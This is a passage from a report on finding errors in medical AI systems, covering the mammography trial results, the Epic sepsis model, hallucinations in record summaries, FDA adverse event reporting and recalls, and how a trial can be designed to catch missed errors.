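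The 2026 results address this. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher than without it. NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* gives the counts:

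| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. The counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also describes the reduction as not statistically significant. Some news reports presented it as an established benefit.

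The improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is firmer, but it came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Cancer was diagnosed in 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each. Some of the extra cancers were therefore probably of a kind that remained undiagnosed in the control group after two years. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If so, double reading missed more cancers than the 93 interval cancers recorded in the control group, and two years of follow-up is too short to count them all.

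### What the mammography trial could not separate

MASAI followed all the women, including those whom both the software and the radiologists had passed as clear, so it could reveal shared errors that a check of disputed cases would miss. But its comparison of interval cancers measures how well the radiologists and software performed together. It doesn't show how often the software was wrong or how often a radiologist corrected it. If the software marked a harmless spot and the radiologist dismissed it, the woman's outcome would not show the error.

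An interval cancer isn't necessarily an error either, because some tumours grow after the screening. Radiologists can re-examine the original mammograms to separate these from missed cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, did this for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the mammograms (31%) and classified these cancers as potentially missed. If the same share applied to the AI group in MASAI, about 25 of its 82 interval cancers would have been visible at screening. This estimate is rough because the programmes differ and signs are easier to see for someone who knows a cancer followed.

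The next step would be to ask why each visible cancer was missed, and the program's score is a useful clue. If a mammogram with a visible cancer scored 10, two radiologists read it and neither acted. If it scored 4, only one radiologist read it, and a second reader, as used in the control group, might have found the cancer.

A study of old mammograms suggests that errors of the second kind are possible. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening got a score of 10 from the version of Transpara used in MASAI. The other 12.9% scored lower, so under MASAI's rules only one radiologist would have read those mammograms. Most of these cancers might still have been found, but any that only the second reader saw would have been missed. MASAI does not rule out such losses, but it is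 good evidence that the gains from AI at least roughly balanced any that occurred.

The same study shows why trial reports should name the program's version. A newer version gave 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers the top score, so it would have sent more of them to two readers. For interval cancers, the share was practically the same (44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one). An update may therefore help a program find the cancers radiologists already detect without helping it find the ones they miss. MASAI offers some reassurance to a hospital that installs the newer version, but the trial did not test that version.

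The subgroup results are reassuring but limited. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports higher sensitivity with AI in every category of age and breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, in whom cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without. Screening programmes commonly record age and breast density, but results grouped by these categories would not necessarily reveal a weakness with a particular appearance of cancer, such as the architectural distortion that another breast screening study linked to missed abnormalities.

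Even this trial was small for studying rare kinds of cancer. More than 53,000 women were in the AI group, but only 420 were diagnosed with cancer. If the program consistently failed on a type that makes up one cancer in 200, the group would have included only about two such cases. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists the limits that the researchers acknowledge: one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The radiologists' experience could matter a great deal for errors. In the experiment with planted suggestions, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings much more often than inexperienced ones, so a screening programme with junior readers might not get the same results.

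### Trials of language models in patient care

Trials need to test language models differently, because one patient may receive a long document or dozens of replies, each with several statements that could be wrong. In the trial of AI-drafted discharge documents for children, the researchers checked the text and found that doctors had missed some wrongly expanded abbreviations.

That kind of error appeared repeatedly in 58 AI drafts, but a rarer kind could easily not have appeared at all. If one draft in 100 contained a dangerous error, there would be a 56% chance that none of the 58 did.

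Another approach starts from what happens to patients and works back to the AI system. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, the protocol for a randomised trial in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery, does this. The chatbot assesses each patient's risk and can recommend that staff step in. The protocol defines a performance error in advance as a clinically important mismatch between the AI output and what happened to the patient. One example is when the chatbot gives no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or unplanned readmission. Another is when it gives a series of high-risk alerts although the patient was not deteriorating and had no new diagnosis or faulty device.

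Staff will record possible errors on standard forms. An independent safety board will review them when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the planned patients have enrolled, with extra meetings if needed. For each error, the board will consider whether the cause was a systematic weakness in the model, poor data or a problem in how people used the system. This plan is much more specific than most of the protocols that Zhong and colleagues reviewed, and it covers missed dangers as well as false alarms.

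The definition still has gaps. Under the first example, an alert issued ten minutes before a cardiac arrest would not count as a miss because it falls within the 48 hours, even though it came too late to help. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if staff prevent the complication, as with the intensive care model. The board would need to know what the nurse found and did to tell the two apart.

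Errors that don't affect the risk assessment are even easier to miss. The chatbot might give a patient the wrong advice about a wound or a drug, and the patient might ignore it or recover anyway. Neither example would capture this error, even though the same advice could harm another patient. To find such errors, someone would have to read a sample of the conversations, including those of patients who recovered without trouble.

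## Errors found in routine use

Hospitals use an AI system on far more patients than any trial includes, so they will eventually encounter errors that were too rare for a trial to reveal, though staff may not recognise them. Researchers can look for errors by comparing the system's outputs with patients' records, but this requires access to the records and a lot of work. Staff and companies can also report individual failures to a regulator, which takes less work but covers only the failures that somebody noticed.

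### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's sepsis model runs inside the electronic record systems the company supplies to hospitals and alerts staff when a patient's record suggests sepsis. According to Mind Matters (2021), Epic kept the details of its algorithms secret, and nobody had published a credible independent test of any of them until an evaluation of the sepsis model appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

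The evaluators examined the records of 38,455 admissions to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mind Matters reports that Epic claimed 76% to 83% accuracy, though these figures are probably AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, not percentages of correct predictions. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while generating alerts for nearly one in five admitted patients.

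A model can do both at once, as an example shows. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 admitted patients develop sepsis and that the model issues alerts for 180 patients:

patients with sepsis flagged: 70 × 1/3 ≈ 23

share of alerts that are correct: 23 / 180 ≈ 13%

About seven alerts in eight are false, and 47 patients with sepsis get no alert. Staff can discover a false alert by examining the patient, but they have no alert to check when the system misses a case. The Michigan evaluation avoided verification bias because it included patients with and without alerts.

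Doctors and nurses also diagnose sepsis without the model, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how many patients got treatment late. It also describes one health system and the version of the model in use there at the time, so it is a poor guide to how the product performs today. But it shows that an AI system can be in routine use while missing most of the cases it is meant to find, and that hospitals may not learn this until somebody goes through the records.

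### Performance drift

When changes in patients, equipment or medical practice alter a system's accuracy over time, researchers call it performance drift.

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a sudden change of this kind. In the weeks after the first COVID-19 admissions, sepsis alerts more than doubled and became less useful because the software did not distinguish well between bacterial sepsis and COVID-19. The developers could not have included COVID-19 in the training data because the disease did not yet exist.

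A hospital can easily notice a jump in alerts, because it can count them without knowing which are right. But a higher count alone doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and some of the extra alerts may have flagged people who needed attention. To tell whether accuracy fell, someone would have to check a sample of the alerts, and of the patients without alerts, against a reference standard.

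Drift can also leave the number of alerts unchanged. Suppose the model in the example still issues 180 alerts per 1,000 patients a year later, but only 12 of them are for patients with sepsis instead of 23. The model would now miss 58 of the 70 cases instead of 47, but a chart of daily alerts would look normal. Slow changes are particularly hard to spot because they have no obvious start date that staff could use to compare results before and after. To detect them, a hospital has to keep checking the model's outputs against what happened to patients.

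### Summaries generated from the record

Many newer tools write text from the hospital record, and researchers have begun to check large numbers of their outputs. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' notes. The team collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital health system.

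Physicians could not realistically have checked all the summaries, so the team built an AI detector to do it. The detector split each summary into single factual statements and flagged those it classified as hallucinated. The team developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where its classifications matched physicians' on 96.95% of 295 statements. It then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in the remaining 671 summaries.

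The headline's "twelve percent of time" suggests that about one summary in eight contains an invention. In fact the figure is the share of single statements. The average summary contained about 60 of them, so the detector flagged about seven per summary:

statements per summary: 40,452 / 671 ≈ 60

flagged statements per summary: 60 × 0.1179 ≈ 7

The detector also makes mistakes, and it disagreed with the physicians on about 3% of the statements in the validation set. If it did so at the same rate elsewhere, the true share of hallucinated statements could range from about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every one was a missed hallucination. Five summaries are too few to be confident even of this range. The count also treats all flagged statements alike, although a slightly wrong date rarely matters as much as an invented allergy.

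The tool used on average only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes are often repetitive or years out of date, so Yesil Science is too harsh in calling this cherry-picking without knowing what the unused notes contained. Still, the one relevant note might be among them. The detector looked for false statements in the summaries, so its 11.79% doesn't count important facts the summaries left out.

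One technical reason for reading so little is a limit on how much text the model can handle. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier summary tool, built with Epic for UC San Diego Health, that ran on the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023. That model could handle 8,192 tokens (fragments of text), including both the notes and the summary. This is a few thousand words, far less than the record of a patient with a long illness, so the tool worked from selected discharge summaries, emergency notes and clinic notes. Doctors who know which notes it used can check the others, but those who don't may take a missing diagnosis as a sign that the patient never had it.

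When the team regenerated the summaries, the meaning also often changed, with only 37.9% of 385 regenerated pairs having the same meaning. Two doctors who open the same patient's record on the same morning could therefore read different histories without knowing it. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure is worrying because a typical summary contains several doubtful statements.

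In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators reviewed 1,469 responses from a system that advises primary care staff in Africa and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 (3.4%). This rate is lower than the 11.79% for the summaries, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 3.4% is a share of whole responses. If the summaries had been scored the same way, nearly every one might have counted as containing an error.

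The evaluators' comments on those 50 responses are more useful than the rate. In 14 responses, the system had misidentified a drug or expanded an abbreviation wrongly, much as the discharge tool did in the paediatric trial. For example, it read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Eight others contradicted the clinician's notes, and eight misinterpreted measurements. One of these flagged a patient's blood oxygen of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. A developer testing the system at sea level might never see this warning, which a clinician in Nairobi would dismiss at once. The comments on the remaining 20 didn't describe the error clearly enough to classify it.

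As in the paediatric trial, the amount of editing can be a misleading sign of accuracy. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of a tool that drafted summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of physician-written summaries, but senior physicians reviewing the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI ones. The residents had probably read the AI drafts less critically.

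Users' impressions can mislead as well. In the pilot of discharge summaries that TechTarget describes, nearly a third of clinicians thought they were saving more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Users who misjudge their own time savings could also misjudge a tool's accuracy, so their survey ratings are weak evidence that the tool is accurate.

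### Who must report an error, and to whom

Studies like these cover a few products in a few hospitals. For other products and hospitals, regulators depend mostly on reports of adverse events. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects them in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report when they suspect that a moderate- or high-risk device contributed to a death or injury. They must also report malfunctions that could have contributed to one. Manufacturers must report within 30 days of learning of the event. Doctors, patients and other individuals may report voluntarily.

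The reporting system was built around devices whose failures people can see. If an infusion pump stops, the nurse hears an alarm, knows which machine failed and can fill in a form. An error in a prediction is harder to notice. Suppose a sepsis model issues no alert for a patient who collapses that night. The staff are busy treating the patient, and sepsis often comes on quickly anyway. For the error to be reported, someone has to notice that an alert should have appeared, attribute its absence to the software rather than to a late blood test or bad luck, and take the time to file a report.

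Each of these steps often fails even for ordinary devices. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, list failure to connect the event with a device, ignorance of how to report and a culture of not reporting. They expect indirect harms from AI to be especially underreported. Most diagnostic errors do harm indirectly, because a wrong output injures a patient only if clinicians act, or fail to act, because of it. Clinicians often miss such errors even in experiments where wrong outputs are common, so many probably go unreported because no one notices them.

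Rules outside the US have the same gap. In 2024, Kale and colleagues found no reporting process specific to AI medical devices, so reports went through the general device procedures. The UK's medicines and devices regulator has issued guidance to help manufacturers decide which events to report. It also publishes manufacturers' field safety notices, which describe corrections to a product but are not reports of the original events.

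As of May 2025, each EU country kept its own database of device incidents, and a shared system, EUDAMED, was still under construction. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Even when someone reports an error, the report can be hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most did not mark which devices use AI. The same product can have different names in different countries. Approvals, incidents and recalls are usually in separate databases that describe devices differently, and the UK's public register doesn't give device names. If the same software failed in the same way in Germany, Australia and the US,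 an investigator might have to match three differently worded reports that each use a different name for it.

The FDA keeps a list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues doubt that it classifies all of them correctly. These databases do not cover software that no regulator treats as a medical device.

### What the American reports contain

The American reports do not label which devices use AI, so researchers studying them started with a list of 508 products said to use it. They searched MAUDE for each product and checked the approval documents and marketing material of every one that turned up. This left 266 events reported between January 2015 and October 2021, involving 25 devices. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the events.

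Manufacturers filed most of the reports (241). Individuals filed 14 voluntarily, and hospitals and similar facilities, where the errors happened, filed 11, or about 4%. Some manufacturers may have learned of an event from a hospital and then reported it themselves, so hospitals may have raised more events than this share suggests.

Of the 266 events, 43 involved harm and 175 involved a hazard that could have caused it. In 23 of the harmful events, a patient was exposed to extra X-rays, for example because a scan stopped halfway and staff had to repeat it. In three others, a moving part of a mammography machine struck the patient. Most of the harms were therefore not wrong diagnoses. Problems with the data going into the AI, such as a faulty image, caused 82% of all events. An incorrect result from the algorithm was the main problem in only 25.

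One AI-specific report among these 25 concerned a program that used a CT scan to estimate blood flow in two heart arteries of a patient who had just had a heart attack. It gave values of 0.83 and 0.92, which indicated no significant problem. This output looked like any other normal result, so nobody would have learned of the error from it alone. The error was found because somebody ran the analysis again and got less than 0.50 for one artery and 0.74 for the other. The patient had an emergency procedure to open an artery.

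The reports of the 25 events probably overrepresent visible faults, because a wrong number on a screen is harder to notice than a scan that stops halfway. The size of this bias can't be determined from the reports. They therefore don't establish that algorithms rarely err or that broken machinery is the main danger.

The same caution applies to the most striking result of the analysis, which concerned how people used the devices:

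| Main problem | Reports | Reports involving harm |
|---|---|---|
| How someone used the device | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| The device or its input data | 248 | 33 (13%) |

Reports about use were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This may be because mistakes in use are more dangerous. For example, a user of an insulin program injected the recommended dose but didn't eat the recommended carbohydrate, and their blood sugar fell too low. It may also be because companies must report malfunctions that could cause injury, while a user who makes a harmless mistake has little reason to tell anybody. Harmless mistakes would then be missing from the table, and the 56% would be too high.

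The two reports of deaths are also hard to interpret. In one, a user had replaced an ultrasound machine's factory settings with their own, and the scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The patient later died, but the effect of the delay in treatment is unknown. The other was an anonymous complaint that an insulin-dosing system lowered patients' blood sugar about twice as fast as other hospitals did, with "several unfortunate outcomes including one patient death". The complaint contained no details of specific cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events. Without the patients' records, nobody can establish whether the software was at fault.

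A later count covered the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The database held 489 events for 36 of them and none for the other 655. The events were 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Cohen (2025) describes an assessment of about 950 devices approved from 2010 through 2023, which concludes that the existing reporting system is not sufficient to properly assess their safety and effectiveness.

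### Why reports cannot give an error rate

A product with no reports may be safe, hardly used, or wrong in ways that nobody notices. The database can't distinguish between these. An invented example shows how badly a count can mislead. Suppose that software A makes 1,000 serious errors a year and software B makes 100. A's errors are subtle, so staff notice 20% of them, attribute 30% of those to the software and report 10% of those. B's errors are obvious, and the corresponding figures are 80%, 80% and 50%:

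reports about A: 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 6

reports about B: 100 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 32

A regulator who ranked products by number of reports would investigate B first, although A makes ten times as many errors. If A's hospitals then trained their staff to recognise its errors, reports about A would rise and the software would seem to have got worse.

Calculating an error rate also requires the number of times people used the software, which MAUDE doesn't record. Thirty reports could come from 3,000 scans or 30 million. A single report can also involve several patients. In one of the 266 events, a wrongly defined calibration curve in radiotherapy planning caused seven patients to receive more radiation than intended.

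Reports are still useful because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure mode exists. Investigators can then look for the same failure in hospitals that keep the AI's outputs, where they can count both errors and uses.

### What recalls add

A company may recall a device to correct or remove it after a problem is found. Recalls depend less on how many people file reports, since one serious fault can be enough. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA authorised between August 1995 and August 2024. By the end of that period, 43 of them (4.8%) had been recalled. Half of those 43 were recalled more than 458 days after authorisation, and a quarter after about three years or longer.

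The 4.8% recall rate is likely to rise, because many of the AI devices were new and one authorised in July 2024 had only a few weeks in which a recall could occur. The median interval from authorisation to recall may also be too short, since slow recalls of recent devices had not happened yet. This interval is a rough measure of how long hospitals used a faulty product if the fault was present from the start, but patients may have been exposed for much less time if an update introduced it.

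Ren and colleagues examined whether devices with little clinical evidence were recalled more often. They used a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups. Where information about clinical studies was missing, the hazard was 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result weakly supports their hypothesis but does not establish it. They nevertheless conclude that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall. The hazard ratio for devices with reports of incorrect use was higher, at 3.33, but its interval also included 1 (0.97 to 10.71).

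Recalls don't isolate AI errors any better than incident reports do. Of the 691 cleared devices, 40 were recalled a total of 113 times, one of them 27 times. Software problems led to 85 of the 113 recalls. Some of these problems could directly mislead a clinician, such as images that might appear flipped or a program that might open another patient's scan for comparison. One recall was for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment. But other recalls had physical causes, such as a probe handle that could crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

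### How few devices have been through a trial

The weakness of reports matters more because most devices had not gone through careful trials before hospitals bought them. For a study published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, researchers searched a trial registry and the medical literature for each of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA up to 5 December 2025. Of these, 34 (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial and 12 had posted results, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*. Only three studies examined outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission, according to HealthDay (2026).

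Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, or about 1,060, but AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports registered trials for only 0.3% of them, or about three. That would leave about 31 devices with trials among the roughly 300 in other specialties, or about one in ten.

These counts may be somewhat low, because a search can miss a trial registered in another country or under an earlier product name. They also leave out retrospective accuracy studies, which can find many errors when investigators audit them properly. But even if three times as many devices had trials, more than 90% of devices would have none.

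The US approval process helps explain this. Of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, 668 went through a route in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company doesn't need to provide independent clinical evidence for every new device. The earlier device may itself have had little clinical testing, so small differences can accumulate from one device to the next without anyone testing the result on patients.

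Most authorised AI devices were not tested for errors in a prospective trial before routine use, and the system for finding errors afterwards depends on someone noticing them. A lack of reports is least reassuring for these devices, because there is no earlier trial to suggest how many errors to expect.

### New ways to report and review errors

In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, extended its reporting network to AI errors, so healthcare providers can use it to report risks from AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A channel that names AI explicitly could help with the missing labels and make staff more likely to think of the software when something goes wrong, but it can't help with errors that nobody recognises.

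*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals adapt surgeons' morbidity and mortality conferences to AI, so that they learn more from the errors they do recognise. In these long-established conferences, colleagues reconstruct a death or complication together and decide what to change, without looking for someone to blame. The AI version would cover near misses as well as harms.

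One of its illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug that patients with arthritis normally take once a week and that can be fatal if taken daily. A patient's medication history is incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere suggests daily use. When asked about a refill, the AI system accepts the daily dose.

The review begins when somebody detects the problem, perhaps a pharmacist who questions the prescription or an auditor reading a sample of records. A clinician then fills in a short form, recording which tool was involved, who was using it, its input and output, what a safe output would have been, and what harm occurred or could have occurred. Clinicians don't have to investigate the software, which should make them more willing to start a review.

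Next, staff save the exact input and output, the software version, what the user saw on the screen and any logs. They must do this quickly because the company may replace that version. If the hospital never kept the logs, the reviewers record that as a weakness to fix but still review the case.

A panel of clinicians, informatics specialists and safety staff, with a pharmacist where needed, then classifies the event in four parts. For the methotrexate case, the classification is roughly:

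| Part | Question | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What exposed the weakness? | Incomplete history and a misleading pill bottle |
| Mechanism | How did the risk arise? | The system deferred to the wrong source and missed a well-known dosing hazard |
| Clinical pathway | How could care be affected? | An unsafe prescription, if the clinician accepted it |
| Corrective action | What should change? | An automatic check of dosing frequency and pharmacist review of high-risk refills |

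Finally, the panel makes someone responsible for the correction, with a deadline and a follow-up plan. The correction may change the software, how it displays its sources, or how the people around it work. Mui and colleagues argue against blaming only the AI or only the clinician, because many events happen only when both contribute. If the methotrexate prescription had reached the patient, the panel would have needed to find out why the doctor signed it and also address the model's error, which could otherwise mislead another doctor.

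The four-part classification could also make cases from different hospitals comparable. Errors at two hospitals might involve different drugs and wrong doses but share the same mechanism, in which the system follows an outside document over a basic safety rule.

There is still little evidence that the method works. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the framework's authors, who would naturally understand its categories in the same way. The cases were also clear-cut medication problems with known right answers. Reviewers at another hospital might disagree more about a real event with missing logs and a patient who had several illnesses. Mui and colleagues call for prospective testing across institutions. Besides agreement, such a test would need to measure the outcome that matters, which is whether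 hospitals that hold these reviews stop the same error from happening again.

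## Designing trials and follow-up to find errors

Incident reports and case reviews depend on somebody noticing an error. Investigators can design a trial to find unnoticed errors too, but they have to arrange most of this before the first patient enrols.

Suppose a trial of 20,000 patients tests an imaginary program that looks for broken neck bones on CT scans in emergency departments. The program labels each scan "fracture" or "no fracture", and a language model drafts a report for the radiologist to edit. A computer randomly assigns half of the patients to have their scans read with the program (the AI group) and half to ordinary reading (the control group).

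### Defining errors and keeping records

Before they see any results, the investigators write down what will count as an error and how serious each kind is. Otherwise, they could later dismiss an embarrassing miss as a borderline case. For their review of trials, Kale and colleagues planned to grade the severity of harms by ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In the neck trial, the worst grade could go to a missed fracture that might injure the spinal cord, and the mildest to a false alarm that a radiologist can dismiss in seconds. The grade depends on what the error could have caused, so errors that a radiologist caught in time still count.

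The investigators also need to count the scans that the program can't read. Under SPIRIT-AI, a protocol should state the minimum quality of the input data and how to handle scans that don't meet it. Cruz Rivera and colleagues explain that rejecting a scan before randomisation keeps the patient out of the trial, while rejecting it afterwards only removes the patient from the analysis. The results leave out the failure in both cases, so the neck trial enrols every patient who needs a scan and records each missing result as a failure.

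For every patient, software stores the scan exactly as the program received it, the output, the drafted report, the time and the program's version, so that investigators can rerun the case later. SPIRIT-AI requires the protocol to state which version the trial will use, and its notes say that investigators should report whether earlier studies tested the same one. A company that runs the program on its own computers could replace that version during the trial, so the contract has to forbid this and require the company to keep the old version available until the analysis is finished. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to buy a program only if they get access to its logs, and investigators should insist on the same access.

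### Recording the radiologist's opinion first

In the AI group, the radiologist enters a first reading, which the software locks before showing her the program's output. She then gives a final reading. If her first reading was right but the output and her final reading were both wrong, the program very probably misled her. Comparing the two groups' totals cannot identify the patients this happened to. Her two readings, compared with the output, also show which patients the program helped her avoid misdiagnosing.

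Radiologists may stick to their first reading, so the trial could underestimate both the help and the harm from a product that normally shows its output at once. For such a product, the investigators can require a first reading on only a random quarter of the AI group's scans. They can also run the program on the control group's scans with its outputs hidden from the radiologists, as in a silent trial, and compare those outputs with readings it could not have influenced. They would then need a plan for what to do when a hidden output suggests a missed fracture.

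### Checking the cases where radiologist and program agree

Suppose radiologists give a first reading for all 10,000 patients in the AI group. They and the program disagree on 600 scans, agree that 400 show a fracture and agree that 9,000 do not.

The investigators send the disagreements to two specialist radiologists from outside the treating team. These reviewers see the scan, any later scans and three months of medical records, but they aren't told which answer came from the program. The investigators also include cases without a disagreement, so that the reviewers can't assume every case contains an error.

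The reviewers have to be independent because a reference standard that depends on the original readers will favour those readers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports this problem in its data. When AI flagged a mammogram that the radiologists had passed as clear, the woman had no further tests, so a real cancer could have counted as a false alarm. The study partly corrected for this by also counting cancers that doctors found later.

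If the reviewers checked only the disagreements in the neck trial, they would find no shared errors, because the radiologist and the program agree on those. The plan therefore covers all three groups of scans:

| Radiologist and program | Patients | Scans checked | Errors the check can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 600 | All 600 | Errors by one but not the other |
| Agree on a fracture | 400 | All 400 | Shared false alarms |
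| Agree on no fracture | 9,000 | 500 chosen at random | Shared misses |

Suppose the reviewers find five fractures among the 500 scans:

error rate in the sample: 5 / 500 = 1%

estimated missed fractures: 9,000 × 0.01 = 90

The estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 209. But even 29 missed fractures would be serious, and checking only the disagreements would have revealed none of them.

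The missed fractures also change the program's accuracy. Suppose the reviewers confirm 380 of the 400 agreed fractures. Among the disagreements, they find 120 fractures that only the program caught and 80 that only the radiologist caught:

sensitivity without the shared misses: (380 + 120) / (380 + 120 + 80) = 86%

sensitivity with them: (380 + 120) / (380 + 120 + 80 + 90) = 75%

With 29 to 209 shared misses, the sensitivity could be from 82% down to 63%. A larger sample would narrow both ranges. If the reviewers checked 2,000 scans and found 20 fractures, the estimate would still be 90 shared misses, but the range would shrink to about 55 to 139.

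*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that the usual corrections work badly when the checked cases include few misses, so investigators can't rely on a formula to fix the bias afterwards. It suggests checking a random sample of people with negative tests, large enough to contain an adequate number of misses. In its example, investigators had checked 97 of 6,745 people with negative tests, less than 2%, and it says a smaller study would need to check a higher share.

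It also notes that people with no sign of disease would have procedures that could cause discomfort or complications. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* notes that invasive or expensive reference tests can be impractical or unethical for a whole study population. In the neck trial, the reviewers can start with the scan and medical records, then offer an MRI, which uses no X-rays, if they are unsure. When only a biopsy can settle the diagnosis, following patients through a disease registry is easier to justify than biopsying patients at random. Many studies lack even registry follow-up. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had linked women with clear screening results to a cancer registry.

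When a reviewer in the neck trial finds a missed fracture, the patient's doctor needs to know the same day. Because this can prevent harm, the investigators review the same share of scans in both groups. If they reviewed only the AI group's scans, only patients in that group would benefit. They still count a fracture missing from the radiologist's signed report as an error, even if the review prevented any harm.

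### Rare patients and variable outputs

Even an AI group of 10,000 patients may include few from a rare subgroup. Ankylosing spondylitis, a disease that can fuse the spine, makes neck fractures more dangerous and harder to see. If 1% of patients have it, about 100 in the AI group will have it, and most of those will have no fracture. The investigators can recruit extra patients with the disease at other hospitals until such patients make up 10% of the AI group.

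The overall error rate then needs correcting, because the trial no longer has the usual mix of patients. Suppose the program is wrong on 20% of patients with the disease and 2% of the others:

error rate in the trial: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%

error rate expected in practice: 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.2%

Extra recruitment helps only with groups that somebody has thought of. To find others, a radiologist should read through all the confirmed errors and look for shared features, as one did in the hip fracture audit.

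The program should always give the same label to the same scan, which the investigators can confirm by rerunning some stored scans. The language model's drafts for the same case may vary between runs, so the investigators rerun a sample of stored cases many times. If an error appears in one run out of ten on average, they need 29 runs of that case to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

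### Stopping rules

An independent safety board reviews the confirmed errors during the trial and can recommend stopping it. SPIRIT requires the protocol to state who is on the board, whether it is independent of the sponsor, when it will see interim results and who makes the final decision to stop.

The protocol also needs a numerical limit. Suppose the investigators would accept one patient in 1,000 for whom the program misleads a radiologist into missing a serious fracture. The board could pause the trial if it confirms four or more such cases in the first 1,000 patients. A program that misleads radiologists at exactly the accepted rate would trigger a pause by chance about 2% of the time. One that misleads them five times as often would trigger a pause only about 74% of the time. Later checks would catch more of these dangerous programs but would also produce more false alarms, so statisticians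 should set the limits for all the checks together.

A total error count can hide a repeated failure of one kind. If the board finds that the program repeatedly misses fractures on scans from one make of scanner, it can stop the program's use with that make and let the rest of the trial continue. The board can act in time only if reviewers assess cases promptly, so they should give a provisional verdict within days and revise it after the three months of follow-up.

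### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomising individual patients requires the smallest trial and puts every scanner and radiologist in both groups. The drawback is contamination, in which the program also affects the control group. A radiologist who reads one scan with the program and the next without it carries her habits from one to the other. If the program has taught her to check a spot she used to overlook, she will also do better without it, and the trial will understate the benefit. If she has come to rely on the program and looks less carefully, her unaided readings will get worse, and the program will seem more helpful than it is.

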